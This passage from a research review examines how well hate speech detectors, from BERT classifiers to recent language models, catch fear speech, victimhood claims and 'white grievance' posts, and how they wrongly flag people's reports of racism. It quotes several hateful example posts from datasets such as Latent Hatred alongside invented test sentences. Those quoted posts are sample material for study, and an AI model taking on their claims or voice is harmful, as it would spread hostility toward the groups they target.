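Annotators labelled 1,142 of the 4,782 messages as fear speech by majority vote. If individual annotators used the label about as often, a second annotator would have agreed with a first one's fear speech label only about half the time. The length of the messages may partly explain the disagreement, because they averaged almost 500 words and annotators had to label a whole message as fear speech if any part seemed to create fear.

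The full dataset is much larger, with 7,845 fear speech messages and 19,107 others, because Saha and colleagues added near-copies of the labelled messages. The copies are useful for studying how messages spread, but they add no new human judgements.

To test whether fear speech looks less abusive than hate speech, the researchers scored both with Perspective, which rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Fear speech averaged 0.48 and hate speech 0.57, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the hate speech consisted of only 155 posts, which the researchers had selected from another dataset using the English words on their list. Those posts came from Twitter and the fear speech from WhatsApp, so the two also differed in length and style, which could explain some of the gap.

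The other WhatsApp messages had an average toxicity closer to that of fear speech. This comparison is fairer because they came from the same groups and also mentioned Muslims. It suggests that no toxicity threshold would separate the two kinds of message well, because a low threshold would flag many harmless messages about Islam and a high one would miss much of the fear speech.

The team also tried two tools made for hate speech. The first was a list of hateful words specific to India. Marking a message as fear speech if it contained any of these words gave a macro F1 of 53. The second, a ready-made hate speech classifier, scored 49. A coin toss would score about 46 to 48 on this mix of messages, so the classifier was barely better than chance and the word list was only slightly better than the classifier.

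Classifiers trained on the fear speech labels did better. The best, XLM-RoBERTa given the first and last 128 tokens of each message, had a macro F1 of 71 but a precision of only 51%. Judging by its other published scores, it caught roughly 70% of the fear speech and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the other messages. These rates are close to those of augmented BERT on *Latent Hatred*, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

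An older method that represents each message as a list of 100 numbers came close, with a macro F1 of 69 and a precision of 49%, so the choice of model made little difference. The annotators often disagreed, so the labels may have limited how well any classifier could do. Saha and colleagues ran their best model on other messages that mentioned Muslims, and it marked about 18,000 as fear speech, but they judged its precision too low to justify analysing the results.

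They also examined 200 of its errors with LIME, a tool that estimates which words most affected a decision. In some cases the model relied on very common words unrelated to the topic. In others it focused on the mention of Muslims but did not detect the fear. One message of the second kind describes a Muslim attack on a religious procession and remarks bitterly that this was "the only thing remaining to happen to Hindus". It reads more like a grievance than a warning, because it doesn't predict anything or tell readers what to fear. This is only one example, but it suggests that a fear speech detector could miss some of the messages most relevant to this report.

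Fear speech messages were also shared by more users, reached more groups and stayed in circulation for longer than the other messages in the study. Members of the same team later published *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (PNAS, 2023). According to Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, that study found fear speech to be widespread and growing, and often to exceed hate speech in reach and engagement. This makes fear speech more important to detect, but it doesn't show that detectors miss it, because a post can also spread widely when a platform's rules allow it.

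Shankaran and colleagues reviewed 37 datasets that could be useful for research on fear speech. Most came from work on related subjects such as propaganda and news framing, and immigration was the most common topic. They argue for keeping fear speech separate from hate speech, because a message can create fear without hostility towards a protected group, as anti-smoking campaigns do. If so, a good fear speech detector might flag a lot of material that isn't hateful.

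No label type in their review is specifically for claims of unfair treatment. The closest is "crisis rhetoric", which describes how populists turn a failure into an existential crisis and often blame elites or outsiders for it. Populism was also one of the least represented subjects. Finding grievance posts in the existing data would also be hard in practice, because only 13 of the 37 datasets included annotation guidelines and only 21 had a working link when the reviewers checked in September 2025.

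### Victimhood in speeches and comments

"Weaponised victimhood" is a strategy in which powerful people present themselves or their allies as victims to justify excluding or retaliating against others. In the 2025 conference paper *Mapping Weaponised Victimhood*, Butcher and De La Iglesia took a first step towards detecting it automatically, using 595 speeches from 2015 to 2024, all attributed to one politician. They do not name him, but one of their two sources is a collection called "Donald Trump's Rallies".

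The researchers split the speeches into passages of about 130 to 160 characters, marked references to people, groups, institutions and ideas, and labelled whether the speaker presented each one positively, negatively or neutrally. In their example "They are targeting our veterans", "they" is negative and "our veterans" is positive. The final dataset has 5,103 labelled references from 3,325 passages. The paper describes the labelling as consistent but doesn't report how many people did it or how often they agreed.

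These labels record who the speaker is for and against, but not who has suffered. In an invented sentence such as "Our veterans are the best in the world", "our veterans" would also be labelled positive, although nobody is a victim. To recognise a victim claim, a program would need at least one more label, for the harm that one group supposedly does to another. It would need another to judge whether the claim was hateful, because a politician can portray supporters as victims without attacking a protected group.

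Butcher and De La Iglesia trained BERT and two related models to find the references and judge how the speaker positioned them. The overall F1 for positioning was between 86 and 88, but this includes words that aren't part of any reference, which are common and easy to label. Without those words, F1 fell to between 48 and 52. Results were similar whether they trained a separate model for each task or combined the tasks in either of two ways.

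The models found about 70% of the labelled words and gave them the right position, but their precision was only around 40%. The training method may have contributed to the low precision, because in two of the three set-ups it gave very little weight to words outside a reference, so the model was barely penalised for marking too many words. Neutral references were the hardest. The models also tended to leave out parts of phrases, such as marking "public health professionals" without the word "our". This omission matters for victim claims because "our" shows whose side the speaker is on.

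Every passage came from the same politician, so the models may have learned his habits rather than a general way of speaking. Butcher and De La Iglesia plan to test their approach on social media, including Reddit. Until they do, the scores are little evidence of how the models would perform on anonymous posts, where a reader often doesn't know who "we" refers to.

The Polish comments about Ukrainians that Baider and colleagues searched for self-victimisation date from April 2020 to April 2021. This was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so they don't reflect attitudes to the refugees who came to Poland afterwards. *Covert hate speech analysed automatically* (Baider, Szczepaniak-Kozak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the search also covered contrasts between "we" and "they". The researchers also measured the general tone of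 the comments with two Polish-language tools, one for emotion and one for hate speech.

The figure of about 30% for negative sentiment covers comments about Ukrainians in general, so it does not measure how many comments express self-victimisation or how often software detects it. The search terms are also broad. A comment mourning Poles who died in the Second World War could contain "victim" and "Pole" without blaming Ukrainians today. The researchers recommend adjusting the software and doing more manual annotation in later studies.

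### How closely the datasets match grievance-framed hate

The results below cover everything each dataset contains, not only victim claims.

| Study | Label | Scope | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (EXIST 2025) | Ideological and inequality | Attacks on feminism, denial of inequality, men as victims | About 10,000 posts across all labels | Normalised ICM of 0.54 across five categories |
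| Samory and colleagues | Denying inequality and rejection of feminism | Claims that equality exists, opposition to feminism | 4,078 labelled texts across all labels | Macro F1 of 63 to 72 on questionnaire statements, sexist or not |
| Saha and colleagues | Fear speech | Messages that create fear of Muslims | 4,782 distinct messages | Macro F1 of 71, precision of 51% |
| Butcher and De La Iglesia | Positive, neutral or negative positioning | References to groups, institutions and ideas in one politician's speeches | 5,103 references | F1 of 48 to 52 |
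| Baider and colleagues | Self-victimisation (a search pattern) | Polish comments about Ukrainians | Two collections of comments | No detection score; about 30% of comments negative |

EXIST is the most relevant to grievance-framed hate because its definition of sexism includes posts that present men as victims. The category in *Call me sexist, but* is nearly as relevant, since it includes resentment of women's supposed privileges. Both datasets confirm that grievance framing is not limited to race, but they don't measure how often a detector misses it.

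The Indian study gives direct evidence only about messages that accuse Muslims of wronging Hindus, and its scores don't separate those messages from warnings about the future. Its main result is that tools that look for abusive language can fail on hostile messages that contain little of it, and this still applies by analogy. The speech study is also relevant by analogy, because a detector must identify whose side a writer is on before it can recognise a grievance, and the models often got this wrong. The Polish study covers the kind of claim this report is about, but it has no detection score, so it can't show whether software recognises such claims.

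## Which words and patterns do the detectors rely on?

Detectors may catch some grievance posts because those posts contain words typical of the white nationalist movement, such as "anti-white" or "white genocide", and miss others because they sound like ordinary talk about fairness. The evidence supports this hypothesis only in part. These words do distinguish grievance posts from other posts, but Qwen must also have caught most of the posts without "anti-white", and both Qwen and BERT missed some posts that contained the movement's language. No published experiment appears to have tested the hypothesis directly on grievance posts.

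### Words typical of the movement

Im proposed the vocabulary explanation after comparing word use across the categories of implicit hate with a log-likelihood test, which finds words that are more common in one category than chance would explain. For white grievance, the top ten were "anti", "genocide", "racist", "whitegenocide", "hate", "code", "antiwhite", "accelerate", "privilege" and "minority". Im suggested that Qwen associates such words with hate groups, and that it usually labels the posts as implicit rather than explicit hate because they lack slurs.

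These words belong to a distinctive vocabulary. *Very Fine People*, Hemphill's report for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared about 275,000 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront with about 510,000 comments from Reddit, a general discussion site. Her logistic regression, a simple model that weights words and two-word phrases, distinguished the two sources with 91% accuracy. The word with the greatest weight towards Stormfront was "anti-white".

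That accuracy measures how well the model identifies where a post came from, not whether it is hateful. Much of the Reddit sample was about games and entertainment, so almost any post about race would look more like Stormfront. A grievance detector must separate hateful posts from harmless ones on the same subject, which is harder. Im's word list doesn't help much with this either, because it compares grievance with other kinds of implicit hate rather than with harmless posts.

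The list also describes the dataset, not Qwen's decisions. To examine those decisions, Im read samples of posts that Qwen had caught and missed, but did not report how many grievance posts in each group contained the typical words. Im did report a similar count for irony. Of 33 ironic posts that Qwen marked as explicit hate, 22 contained at least one of six words, including "jews", "hitler" and "kill", compared with only 3 of the 33 that Qwen missed. The difference is too large to be chance, but Im seems to have chosen the words after looking at the flagged posts, which would exaggerate the difference.

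The missed grievance posts that Im quotes do not fit the hypothesis neatly. In the best example of ordinary wording, the writer says she is white and happy and asks whether that makes her a racist. Yet the post contains "racist", one of the ten typical words, and a misspelling of "supremacist". Another missed post urges white people to donate to "pro-white groups", and Hemphill lists "pro-white" among the terms most associated with Stormfront. Im attributes this miss to the word's ambiguity. Even if that is true, movement vocabulary isn't always enough for Qwen to flag a post.

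A rough calculation limits how much "anti-white" can explain. Six of the twenty grievance posts described earlier from the public data contained the term or a close variant. Suppose that 30% of the grievance posts in Im's test also contained it, and that Qwen caught every one of them. Since Qwen caught 86.4% of all the grievance posts, it must have caught this share of the posts without the term:

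(86.4 − 30) / 70 = 81%

Twenty posts are too few to give a precise share, but even if half of the grievance posts contained "anti-white", the result would be 73%. The term therefore cannot be the main reason Qwen detects grievance posts. A wider set of movement terms might explain more. The word "white", which appeared in nineteen of the twenty posts, could also be a strong cue, but a word that common cannot explain why Qwen missed some of the posts.

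Im also cites the differences between categories as support for the vocabulary explanation. Qwen missed inferiority, irony and threats most often, and Im describes the typical words of these categories as the least hateful. That description is doubtful for inferiority, whose typical words include "savage", "parasite" and "degenerate". The three categories are also the ones to which ElSherief and colleagues added posts, so they differ from grievance in more than vocabulary.

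Im's findings on tone raise a further problem, because most of the missed grievance posts in the sample were restrained, while most of those marked as explicit hate were alarmist. Alarmist writers are also more likely to use phrases such as "white genocide", so reading the posts cannot show whether Qwen responded to the phrase, the tone or the accusation itself.

### What BERT missed and wrongly flagged

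To find out what made implicit hate difficult for BERT, ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen posts that their augmented model had missed. They identified seven features:

| Feature | Share of missed posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or the framing of a group | 25% | "three Muslims convicted" |
| A relation between statements that the reader must supply | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
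| Colloquial or idiomatic language | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | "#WPWW", for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Commonsense knowledge | 11% | "POC need us and not the other way around" |
| Metaphor | 7% | "a mongrel future" |

The shares add up to 109%, so some posts have more than one feature. In the second example, the word "and" suggests that the writer likes the man because he is white. Neither half of the sentence has this meaning on its own, so a detector that judges the words separately has little to detect.

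The sample of 100 posts covers all implicit hate. Between a quarter and a third were probably grievance posts, judging by the estimated number of misses in each category, but ElSherief and colleagues don't say which features those posts had.

BERT missed the posts with coded symbols even though they contained movement language, which is evidence against a simple version of the vocabulary hypothesis. A symbol can help a detector only if the model has learned what it signals, and a rare hashtag appears in few training examples. Most of the other features fit the hypothesis better because they involve hostility in fairly ordinary words.

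But the shares don't show that any of these features caused a miss. We would also need to know how common each feature was among the posts that BERT caught. If 15% of those also contained coded symbols, the symbols would have made no difference. ElSherief and colleagues add in a footnote that they labelled 100 false positives from plain BERT and found a similar distribution. Unless they meant "false negatives", the same features are about as common in harmless posts that BERT wrongly flagged, and the list would describe the dataset's language more than the causes of misses.

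The false positives also revealed identity-term bias, the tendency to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. This bias arises when the name appears mostly in hateful posts in the training data. BERT flagged too many tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black", and it was especially likely to misclassify these tweets as stereotypes.

ElSherief and colleagues report that BERT wrongly associated white grievance with "all diversity-related discourse", a broader cue than a name. They give no count, so "all" may be an exaggeration, but the finding suggests that BERT learned the subject of grievance posts and not only the movement's slogans. A university's announcement of a diversity scheme would then resemble a grievance post to the model, and a complaint from someone who had experienced racism might too.

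### How one cue causes both kinds of error

A detector that relies on a single cue can miss hateful posts and flag harmless ones. Suppose the term "anti-white" appears in 60 of 100 hateful grievance posts and 30 of 100 harmless posts about race, including news reports and criticism of the term itself. A detector that flags every post containing the term would miss 40 hateful posts and wrongly flag 30 harmless ones.

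| | Contains "anti-white" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless | 30 | 70 |
| Share hateful | 67% | 36% |

If a detector uses only whether a post contains the term, the best it can do is flag every post with the term and pass every post without it. It then misses 40 hateful posts and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help. The detector can give only two scores, one for posts with the term and one for posts without it, so any threshold that changes the result would flag either every post or none.

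Detectors miss hateful posts that lack the term because they treat its absence as evidence that a post is harmless. In a detector that also uses other cues, giving the term more weight can increase both these misses and false alarms. Harmless posts that mention the term score higher, and hateful posts without it score lower relative to posts that contain it.

Emotional words can also cause both false alarms and missed hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) presents FAID, a detection method that sends straightforward comments to a simpler model and looks for missing background in the others. In one error, the simpler model marked a comment praising a player's moves as hate because it contained aggressive words. In another, positive words such as "enjoy" led FAID to infer a harmless context and miss a malicious reference to the persecution of a minority. These individual examples don't show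 how often such errors happen.

### How to test whether a detector relies on a cue

Error analysis shows which words appear in the posts a detector misclassifies, but it can't show whether those words cause the mistakes. To test that, researchers have to change one thing in a post, keep the rest the same and see whether the detector's label changes.

The simplest way to test whether a detector relies on a word is to mask it. A researcher removes "anti-white" from many posts, records how far each hate score falls, and compares the result with the effect of removing other words of similar length and position. A much larger fall for "anti-white" would show that the detector relies on the term. But removing a word can also remove the accusation, in which case a lower score would be correct. It can also leave an odd sentence that the detector handles badly for unrelated reasons.

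Changing only the name of a group avoids broken sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to do this. In one prompt, the researchers asked a model to find the group term in a post and replace it with another of the same type, such as one religion with another. This produced 15,175 altered posts. A second prompt, which included a fixed list of replacement terms to give them more control, produced 21,562.

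Swapping group names works best when the correct label should stay the same, as with "I hate Muslims" and "I hate immigrants". It works less well for grievance. Replacing "white people" with "Black people" in the claim that white people are the real victims of racism greatly changes its meaning, and the *Latent Hatred* definition of white grievance excludes the new claim. A detector that flags only the original could therefore be applying the definition correctly.

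Matched pairs can handle this problem because they change whether a post is hateful while keeping most of its words. The edited texts that Samory and colleagues collected for sexism are of this kind. A test of the vocabulary hypothesis would need to vary both the claim and the wording, so it would have four groups of posts:

| | Movement vocabulary | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful grievance | "they say they are anti-racist but what they really are is anti-white!" | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" |
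| Harmless | "The leaflet called the scholarship anti-white." | "My manager told me in March that she would not promote a white man, and I kept the email." |

The top row contains real posts from *Latent Hatred*, and the bottom row contains invented examples. A detector that relied only on vocabulary would flag the left-hand column, while one that recognised the accusation would flag the top row. A proper test would need many examples in each group, matched as closely as possible in length, topic and tone, and several people would have to agree on the labels first.

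Researchers can also test a detector on data from a different source. If its score falls sharply, it had probably learned patterns specific to the training data. This test is less precise than the others, because two sources usually differ in topics, writers and labelling rules as well as vocabulary. However, it is closer to ordinary use, since a platform's posts will not look exactly like a research dataset.

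### HateCheck and the effect of group names

*HateCheck* is the best-known set of controlled tests. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a detector might need and chose 29 to test. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences with similar wording.

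Most of the sentences come from templates in which only the name of a group changes. The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. Röttger and colleagues removed unclear sentences and others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 test cases.

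They tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each labelled correctly in six of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike, such as "I hate immigrants" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
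| Positive statements, such as "I love immigrants" | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Statements that quote hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hateful statements with a negation | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

The first BERT classifier flagged 88.6% of the statements of hatred and 78.3% of the positive statements, so the name of a group affected its output much more than whether the statement said "hate" or "love". Perspective did better on neutral statements but flagged 84.4% of the statements that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja's perfect scores on the positive and neutral statements are little evidence that it can distinguish them from hateful ones, because it flagged almost nothing.

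These figures are strong evidence that detectors from 2020 relied on surface cues, because the harmless sentences differ from hateful ones by only a few words. They do not measure how well the detectors recognized grievance, because HateCheck has no grievance test and does not include white people or men among the groups it names. Röttger and colleagues also left out types of speech where people disagree about what counts as hateful, which would exclude many grievance posts.

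Wang and Song (2026) show in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that language models still respond differently to different groups. They prompted four models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% (the average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones). The test sentences have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them during training.

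Wang and Song then looked at 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. For each group, they calculated:

excess miss rate = miss rate for this group − average miss rate for the other six groups

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.8%) but only about 1.5% of the same statements about other groups, an excess of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's excess for women was 4.4 points. Only the group name changed, so the name must have caused the difference.

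Hy4's explanations suggest why it missed some hateful statements about women. In 30 templates, it missed the statement about women but caught the same statement about another group. In 22 of these, it explained the statement about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited protected status for the other group. For example, it treated "women like you" as an insult to one person but the same phrase about trans people as group hatred. Wang and Song treat these explanations as the models' stated reasons, not as proof of how they reached a verdict.

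Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. It also led one model to miss more hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition doesn't name. A definition that covers only attacks that name minorities could therefore have unexpected effects on how models classify posts that blame "anti-racists" or "the media".

The models also flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others, but most of these differences disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. The differences came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. In this respect the models are a clear improvement on the BERT classifiers of 2020, which often flagged a sentence just because it named a group. The newer models' remaining bias is mostly that they miss hate against some groups more often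 than others.

Hy4 missed the hateful statement "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" because it treated it as legitimate comment on immigration policy, which is close to what the second half of the vocabulary hypothesis predicts. But political wording alone cannot explain why Hy4 missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The hostility may have looked acceptable because the statements combined political wording with a group that features in ordinary policy debates. Many grievance posts do the same, but Wang and Song's templates cannot show whether the models miss them for this reason.

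### Training on one kind of sentence

A detector can also depend on the kinds of sentences in its training data. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dataset of implicit abuse that Wiegand and colleagues had built from a single sentence pattern. Each tweet has gay people, Jews, Muslims or women as the subject of a verb with a negative meaning, as in "jews are disrupting the world peace".

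Parent and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on these tweets and tested them in two ways. One test used other tweets from the same dataset. The other used implicitly abusive tweets from AbuseEval, which have more varied sentences, and asked whether each one was directed at an identity group. They also tried adding a fifth of the AbuseEval tweets to the training data. The table gives macro F1:

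| Classifier | Same dataset | AbuseEval tweets | AbuseEval tweets, after adding some to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

Guessing would score about 50 on data like these, so two of the classifiers did little better than chance on the new tweets. Unfamiliar groups explain only part of the drop, because scores were still only 52.4 to 65.3 when Parent and colleagues limited the hateful tweets to groups in the original training data. The improvement after adding AbuseEval tweets shows that the new tweets were not simply too difficult.

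Parent and colleagues conclude that the sentence pattern had biased the training data. Their results show that the classifiers depended on the source, but don't isolate sentence structure as the cause, because the datasets also differed in subject and language. Nearly all the non-identity examples in AbuseEval were another kind of abuse, whereas the original dataset contrasted hateful tweets with non-abusive ones. When the researchers replaced the other abuse with harmless tweets, two of the three scores fell further.

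The pattern also can't have worked as a simple shortcut during training, because the harmless tweets followed it too. The more likely problem is that the training data covered too narrow a range of abuse for the classifiers to recognise other forms. The same could happen with *Latent Hatred*, where every post, hateful or harmless, had to contain at least one keyword. A detector trained on it can't succeed just by finding a keyword, but it may learn little about grievance posts without one.

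Parent and colleagues avoided large language models because the test tweets might have been in their training data. Their results therefore apply to simple classifiers and may overstate the problem for newer ones. The embedding models that Cheremetiev and colleagues tested, for example, transferred better between datasets than earlier systems.

### Giving profanity less weight

Profanity is a poor cue for finding white supremacists' posts if they often write politely. Hemphill found that swear words were common on Reddit but not on Stormfront or in a sample of "alt-right" Twitter accounts. She argues that politeness helps white supremacists appear respectable. Twitter might have removed profane posts before she collected the data, but she considers this unlikely.

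Hemphill recommends that platforms looking for white supremacist speech give profanity less weight, and says they can even count it as evidence against a match. Phrases such as "white genocide" would count as evidence for a match. Giving profanity less weight makes sense for grievance posts, because a lack of swearing would no longer make them look harmless. Counting it as evidence against a match is riskier, because a hateful post would then score lower for containing a swear word.

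It is also unclear how often existing detectors wrongly flag profanity. Hemphill says that Perspective flags too much profane speech, but all four systems in Röttger and colleagues' study correctly left at least 98% of harmless sentences with profanity unflagged. Many of those sentences were simple exclamations, such as a complaint about a bad day, so they may have been easier to classify than real arguments in which people swear at each other. *Latent Hatred* cannot resolve this because it excludes posts with listed swear words.

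Hemphill did not build and test a detector with the new weights. Giving "white genocide" more weight would probably catch more posts that promote the conspiracy theory, but it would also raise the scores of articles that debunk it. She recognises that words alone are not enough and advises platforms to use models that represent whole posts, and to train them on extra data from extremist sites. The training data would also need harmless posts about race, or the detector could learn to recognise the subjects common on Stormfront instead of the hostility in its posts.

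## Can a detector separate hostile grievance from a sincere complaint of discrimination?

A detector can often distinguish a complaint about one decision from an accusation against a whole group, because the wording usually differs, but it cannot determine from a single post whether the complaint is true or sincere. A system that flags more complaints about race to catch hostile grievance will probably also flag more people who report racism they have experienced, and there is good evidence that moderation tools already flag such reports disproportionately.

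### Wrongly flagged reports of racism

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including the latest large language models at the time, on real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Users also disproportionately reported such posts for removal.

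*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a doctoral thesis that preceded the article, found that algorithms and people both censored disclosures of racial discrimination more heavily than negative posts unrelated to race, so negative content in general can't explain the difference. Quotation probably contributes, because people who report abuse often have to repeat it, and quoted hate also misled most of the detectors in the HateCheck tests.

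The findings show that the error affects people with a sincere complaint, and that letting human users decide doesn't remove it. They don't give a false-positive rate for a grievance detector, because a disproportionate rate need not be a high one and posts on a neighbourhood platform differ from those in *Latent Hatred*.

The harm also extends to people who only see the post suppressed. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw this happen came to view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively.

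Lee and colleagues then reframed the guidelines that tell users what to flag. People across the political spectrum silenced fewer disclosures as a result, which suggests that some of the original flagging came from how they understood the rules, not only from their politics. A platform that adopted the new wording would still need to check that users kept reporting hostile posts, because Im's prompts generally reduced false positives only by increasing misses.

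*Latent Hatred* offers no way to measure this error for complaints about race. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) comes close, with a measure of how much more often a service wrongly filters harmless text about an identity group than other harmless text. The study audited five moderation services on seven datasets and found that they wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more than other speech. Its nine groups include white people, non-white people, men and women, so researchers could use the same approach to compare complaints from majorities and minorities. But they would need new test posts, because a text about a group is not necessarily a complaint by one of its members.

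### Four versions of a complaint

The four sentences below and the company are invented. The sentences differ in the race of the person complaining and in whether the complaint is about one employer or a whole group.

| | A specific act by one employer | Blame on a whole group |
|---|---|---|
| White writer | "Norvale Foods refused to promote me because I am white." | "Black people keep us white people out of good jobs." |
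| Black writer | "Norvale Foods refused to promote me because I am Black." | "White people keep us Black people out of good jobs." |

A detector can find the differences between the two columns in the text. In the left-hand column, the writer accuses a company of one refusal and makes no claim about what people of another race are like. In the right-hand column, the subject of the sentence is a race and the verb "keep" describes a general practice, so the accusation covers people who have never made a hiring decision.

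The rows differ only in the races named. A detector that flags one of the Norvale sentences and passes the other is responding to the race of the person complaining, which is a clear error under any definition discussed so far. People disagree about whether the two sentences in the right-hand column deserve the same label.

Other differences depend on facts outside the text. To know whether a Norvale sentence is true, someone would need the company's records, its stated reasons and the qualifications of whoever got the job. The writer's position and the setting also matter. A person who has never worked at Norvale cannot be making a sincere complaint about it. If fifty accounts post the same sentence on one evening, with only the company's name changed, they are probably running a campaign, but each post on its own would look like an ordinary complaint.

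These facts can't replace reading the accusation itself. If an employee is wrong about why Norvale refused the promotion, the complaint is false but not hateful. A white nationalist who writes that Black people keep white people out of good jobs is disparaging Black people, even if the belief is sincere. A detector should therefore look for disparagement of a group rather than signs that the writer is lying.

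The right-hand column also shows how background knowledge can lead readers to different judgments. A Black writer may be exaggerating a real history of discrimination by white employers, and a reader who knows that history may take "white people" to mean those who did the hiring. The white writer may have a company's diversity policy in mind, but managers adopt such policies, and the sentence blames Black people in general, including those who never benefited from one. A detector that literally applied a rule against generalising about groups would flag both sentences, while one that considered history might flag only the white writer's.

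Many real posts have features of both hostile grievance and sincere complaint. "Companies don't promote white men any more" is a general claim, but it blames companies and doesn't mention another race. The reader has to decide whether the writer also resents the people who get promoted instead.

### A majority-group complaint at the Supreme Court

A member of a majority can bring a serious discrimination claim, as Marlean Ames did. Ames, a heterosexual woman, joined the Ohio Department of Youth Services in 2004 and applied for a new position there in April 2019, according to the law firm Proskauer. She said the department gave the promotion to a gay woman, then demoted Ames and replaced her with a gay man, CBS News reports.

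Ames sued under Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that bans discrimination at work. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard her case, applied a "background circumstances" rule, which required majority-group plaintiffs to meet a higher standard of evidence than other plaintiffs. On 5 June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Court held that neither the text of Title VII nor the Court's precedents support such a rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote for the Court that the standard of proof is the same whether or not the plaintiff belongs to a majority group.

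The Supreme Court set aside the Sixth Circuit's ruling for the department, which had been made without a trial, and sent the case back without finding that the department had discriminated against Ames. More than six years after Ames applied for the position, and with lawyers on both sides, the courts had still not settled what happened. A detector could not determine this from one post.

The decision is a reason not to treat a discrimination complaint as suspect just because the person making it belongs to a majority, although it interprets employment law and doesn't govern how researchers label posts. If Ames had posted "My department passed me over because I'm straight", her sentence would have belonged in the left-hand column of the table because it accuses her employer, not gay people.

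Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, is harder to classify. PBS quotes Thomas as writing that some of the country's "largest and most prestigious employers have overtly discriminated against" members of majority groups. He cited a brief from America First Legal, a conservative group that Trump aide Stephen Miller founded.

Thomas's statement generalises about only some employers. It presents majority groups as victims of discrimination, which is close to the *Latent Hatred* definition of white grievance, but it doesn't describe them as the real victims of racism or express resentment of a minority's privileges. An annotator who applied the definition strictly would not label it white grievance. One who recognised the argument from political campaigns might. In an anonymous tweet, the same sentence would lose the legal context that marks it as an arguable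 claim about employers.

### Should the label cover only majorities?

The argument for a majority-only category starts from the claims of victimhood that sociologists have documented among white separatists and nativists. Annotators who have a name for this pattern are more likely to notice it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, gives a comparable example. Antisemitic conspiracy theories often contain no slurs, and earlier ideas of hate speech overlooked this kind of covert hate.

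The ADL wants platforms to use models and procedures designed for extremist speech, because white supremacist speech is so rare online that models trained on general internet speech cannot find it. A narrow category gives a specialised model a clearly defined target to learn.

Another argument concerns power. Delgado and Stefancic (2023) discuss an article by Díaz that was one of the first to apply critical race theory to content moderation. Critical race theory studies how law and institutions sustain racial inequality, and Díaz concludes that moderation will fail unless it accounts for how racism works. The article is about platforms rather than dataset labels, but it suggests why someone might treat the two sentences in the right-hand column differently. If white people have more power over who gets good jobs, the white writer's accusation reverses the actual power relationship and may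 help to justify it.

A critic can reply that this label requires a political judgement. Annotators have to decide whether a minority's privilege is merely "perceived" and who the "real" victims of racism are, and people disagree about both for reasons other than hatred. The category can also include arguable or true claims, such as the complaint about UK Sport's funding. Bloomberg Law's column *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025) takes the ultimate lesson of the Ames case to be that discrimination against a majority is just as bad as discrimination against a minority. Someone who accepts that principle could reasonably ask why only complaints of discrimination against a majority have a category of hate named after them.

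According to the same column, others find the message discouraging because many people believe that discrimination against minorities is especially common and harmful. A defender of the category can accept the Court's ruling and still hold this view. People can give every individual the same hearing without accepting the claim that white people as a group are racism's main victims.

Defenders can also point out that *Latent Hatred* assigned categories only to posts that crowd workers had already judged hateful. In principle, the "white grievance" label therefore describes a kind of hate and doesn't make a complaint hateful.

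This separation is not maintained in practice. Im's prompt told Qwen to check whether a post was white grievance as part of classifying it as hateful or not, so the category's name itself could lead to a hate label. BERT also learned to associate the category with talk about diversity in general.

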